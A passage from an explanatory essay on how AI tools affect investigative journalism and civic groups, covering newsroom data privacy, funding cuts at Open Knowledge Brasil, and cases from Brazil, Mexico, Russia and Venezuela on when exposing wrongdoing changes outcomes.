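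A reporter who uploads a leaked archive to a commercial chatbot gives a copy to the company that runs it, and a court may be able to order that company to hand it over. Newsrooms can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

A shortage of money is the more immediate threat. Open Knowledge Brasil has shrunk from 15 staff to eight, all part-time. It never received money directly from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, but when the agency effectively closed in 2025, many other groups began competing for Open Knowledge Brasil's donors. The group's director, Haydée Svab, told Schneier and Sanders that AI coding tools let fewer and less specialised developers maintain complex projects. This lowers costs but does not replace the lost income. Campagnucci says donors have also been reluctant to pay for dull work such as labelling data. George and Klaus add that AI projects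 led by governments or technology firms tend to have more resources than those led by civic groups.

Newsrooms could lose readers to the same technology. If people get an investigation's findings from a chatbot, they have less reason to visit the newspaper that paid for it. With fewer readers, the newspaper would lose income and the kind of direct audience that made local radio so important in Brazil.

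### Where finding was the scarce step

Kerley, in *AI for Civil Society*, expects AI to help most where small groups have to make sense of large datasets. Local government in democracies fits that description best. Brazilian voters re-elected corrupt and clean mayors at about the same rate when the audit came after the election, evidently because they didn't know which were which. Once somebody found the corruption and told them about it, they acted. A town with published records, a trusted local outlet and no investigative reporter probably has the most to gain from a language model.

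National politics is different, because the most prominent officials already attract plenty of scrutiny. Mexico's president from 2018 to 2024, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, reportedly made more than 100,000 false, misleading or unprovable claims at his press conferences in four years. *Adaptation and Innovation* (Linzer, Zommer and Vesteinsson, 2025) reports that fact-checkers there have used AI for several years to speed up their work. In it, Daniel Moreno, who founded the news site Animal Político, says that journalists spent six years calling the president a liar, with evidence, and his party still won easily in 2024. Voters may have had other good reasons to support the party, but they already had plenty of fact-checks, and more would probably have changed little.

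In autocracies, finding wrongdoing has rarely been the main obstacle. In January 2021, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and his team released a film about a palace that they said belonged to Vladimir Putin. It has had more than 100 million views on YouTube. Unlike many Brazilian audits, the film reached its audience, but Russians had no free election in which to act on it. Within months, a court banned Navalny's organisation as extremist. He died in prison in 2024, and Putin is still president.

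Under repressive governments, AI may help journalists more with publishing safely than with reading contracts. Around Venezuela's disputed 2024 election, journalists had AI-generated presenters read the news so that the authorities couldn't identify and arrest the people who had reported it. Research on 3G networks suggests that such reports can still lower a ruler's approval where the internet is uncensored. For lower approval to have consequences, though, people must protest or the ruler's own supporters must split, and a language model that reads contracts can't bring about either.
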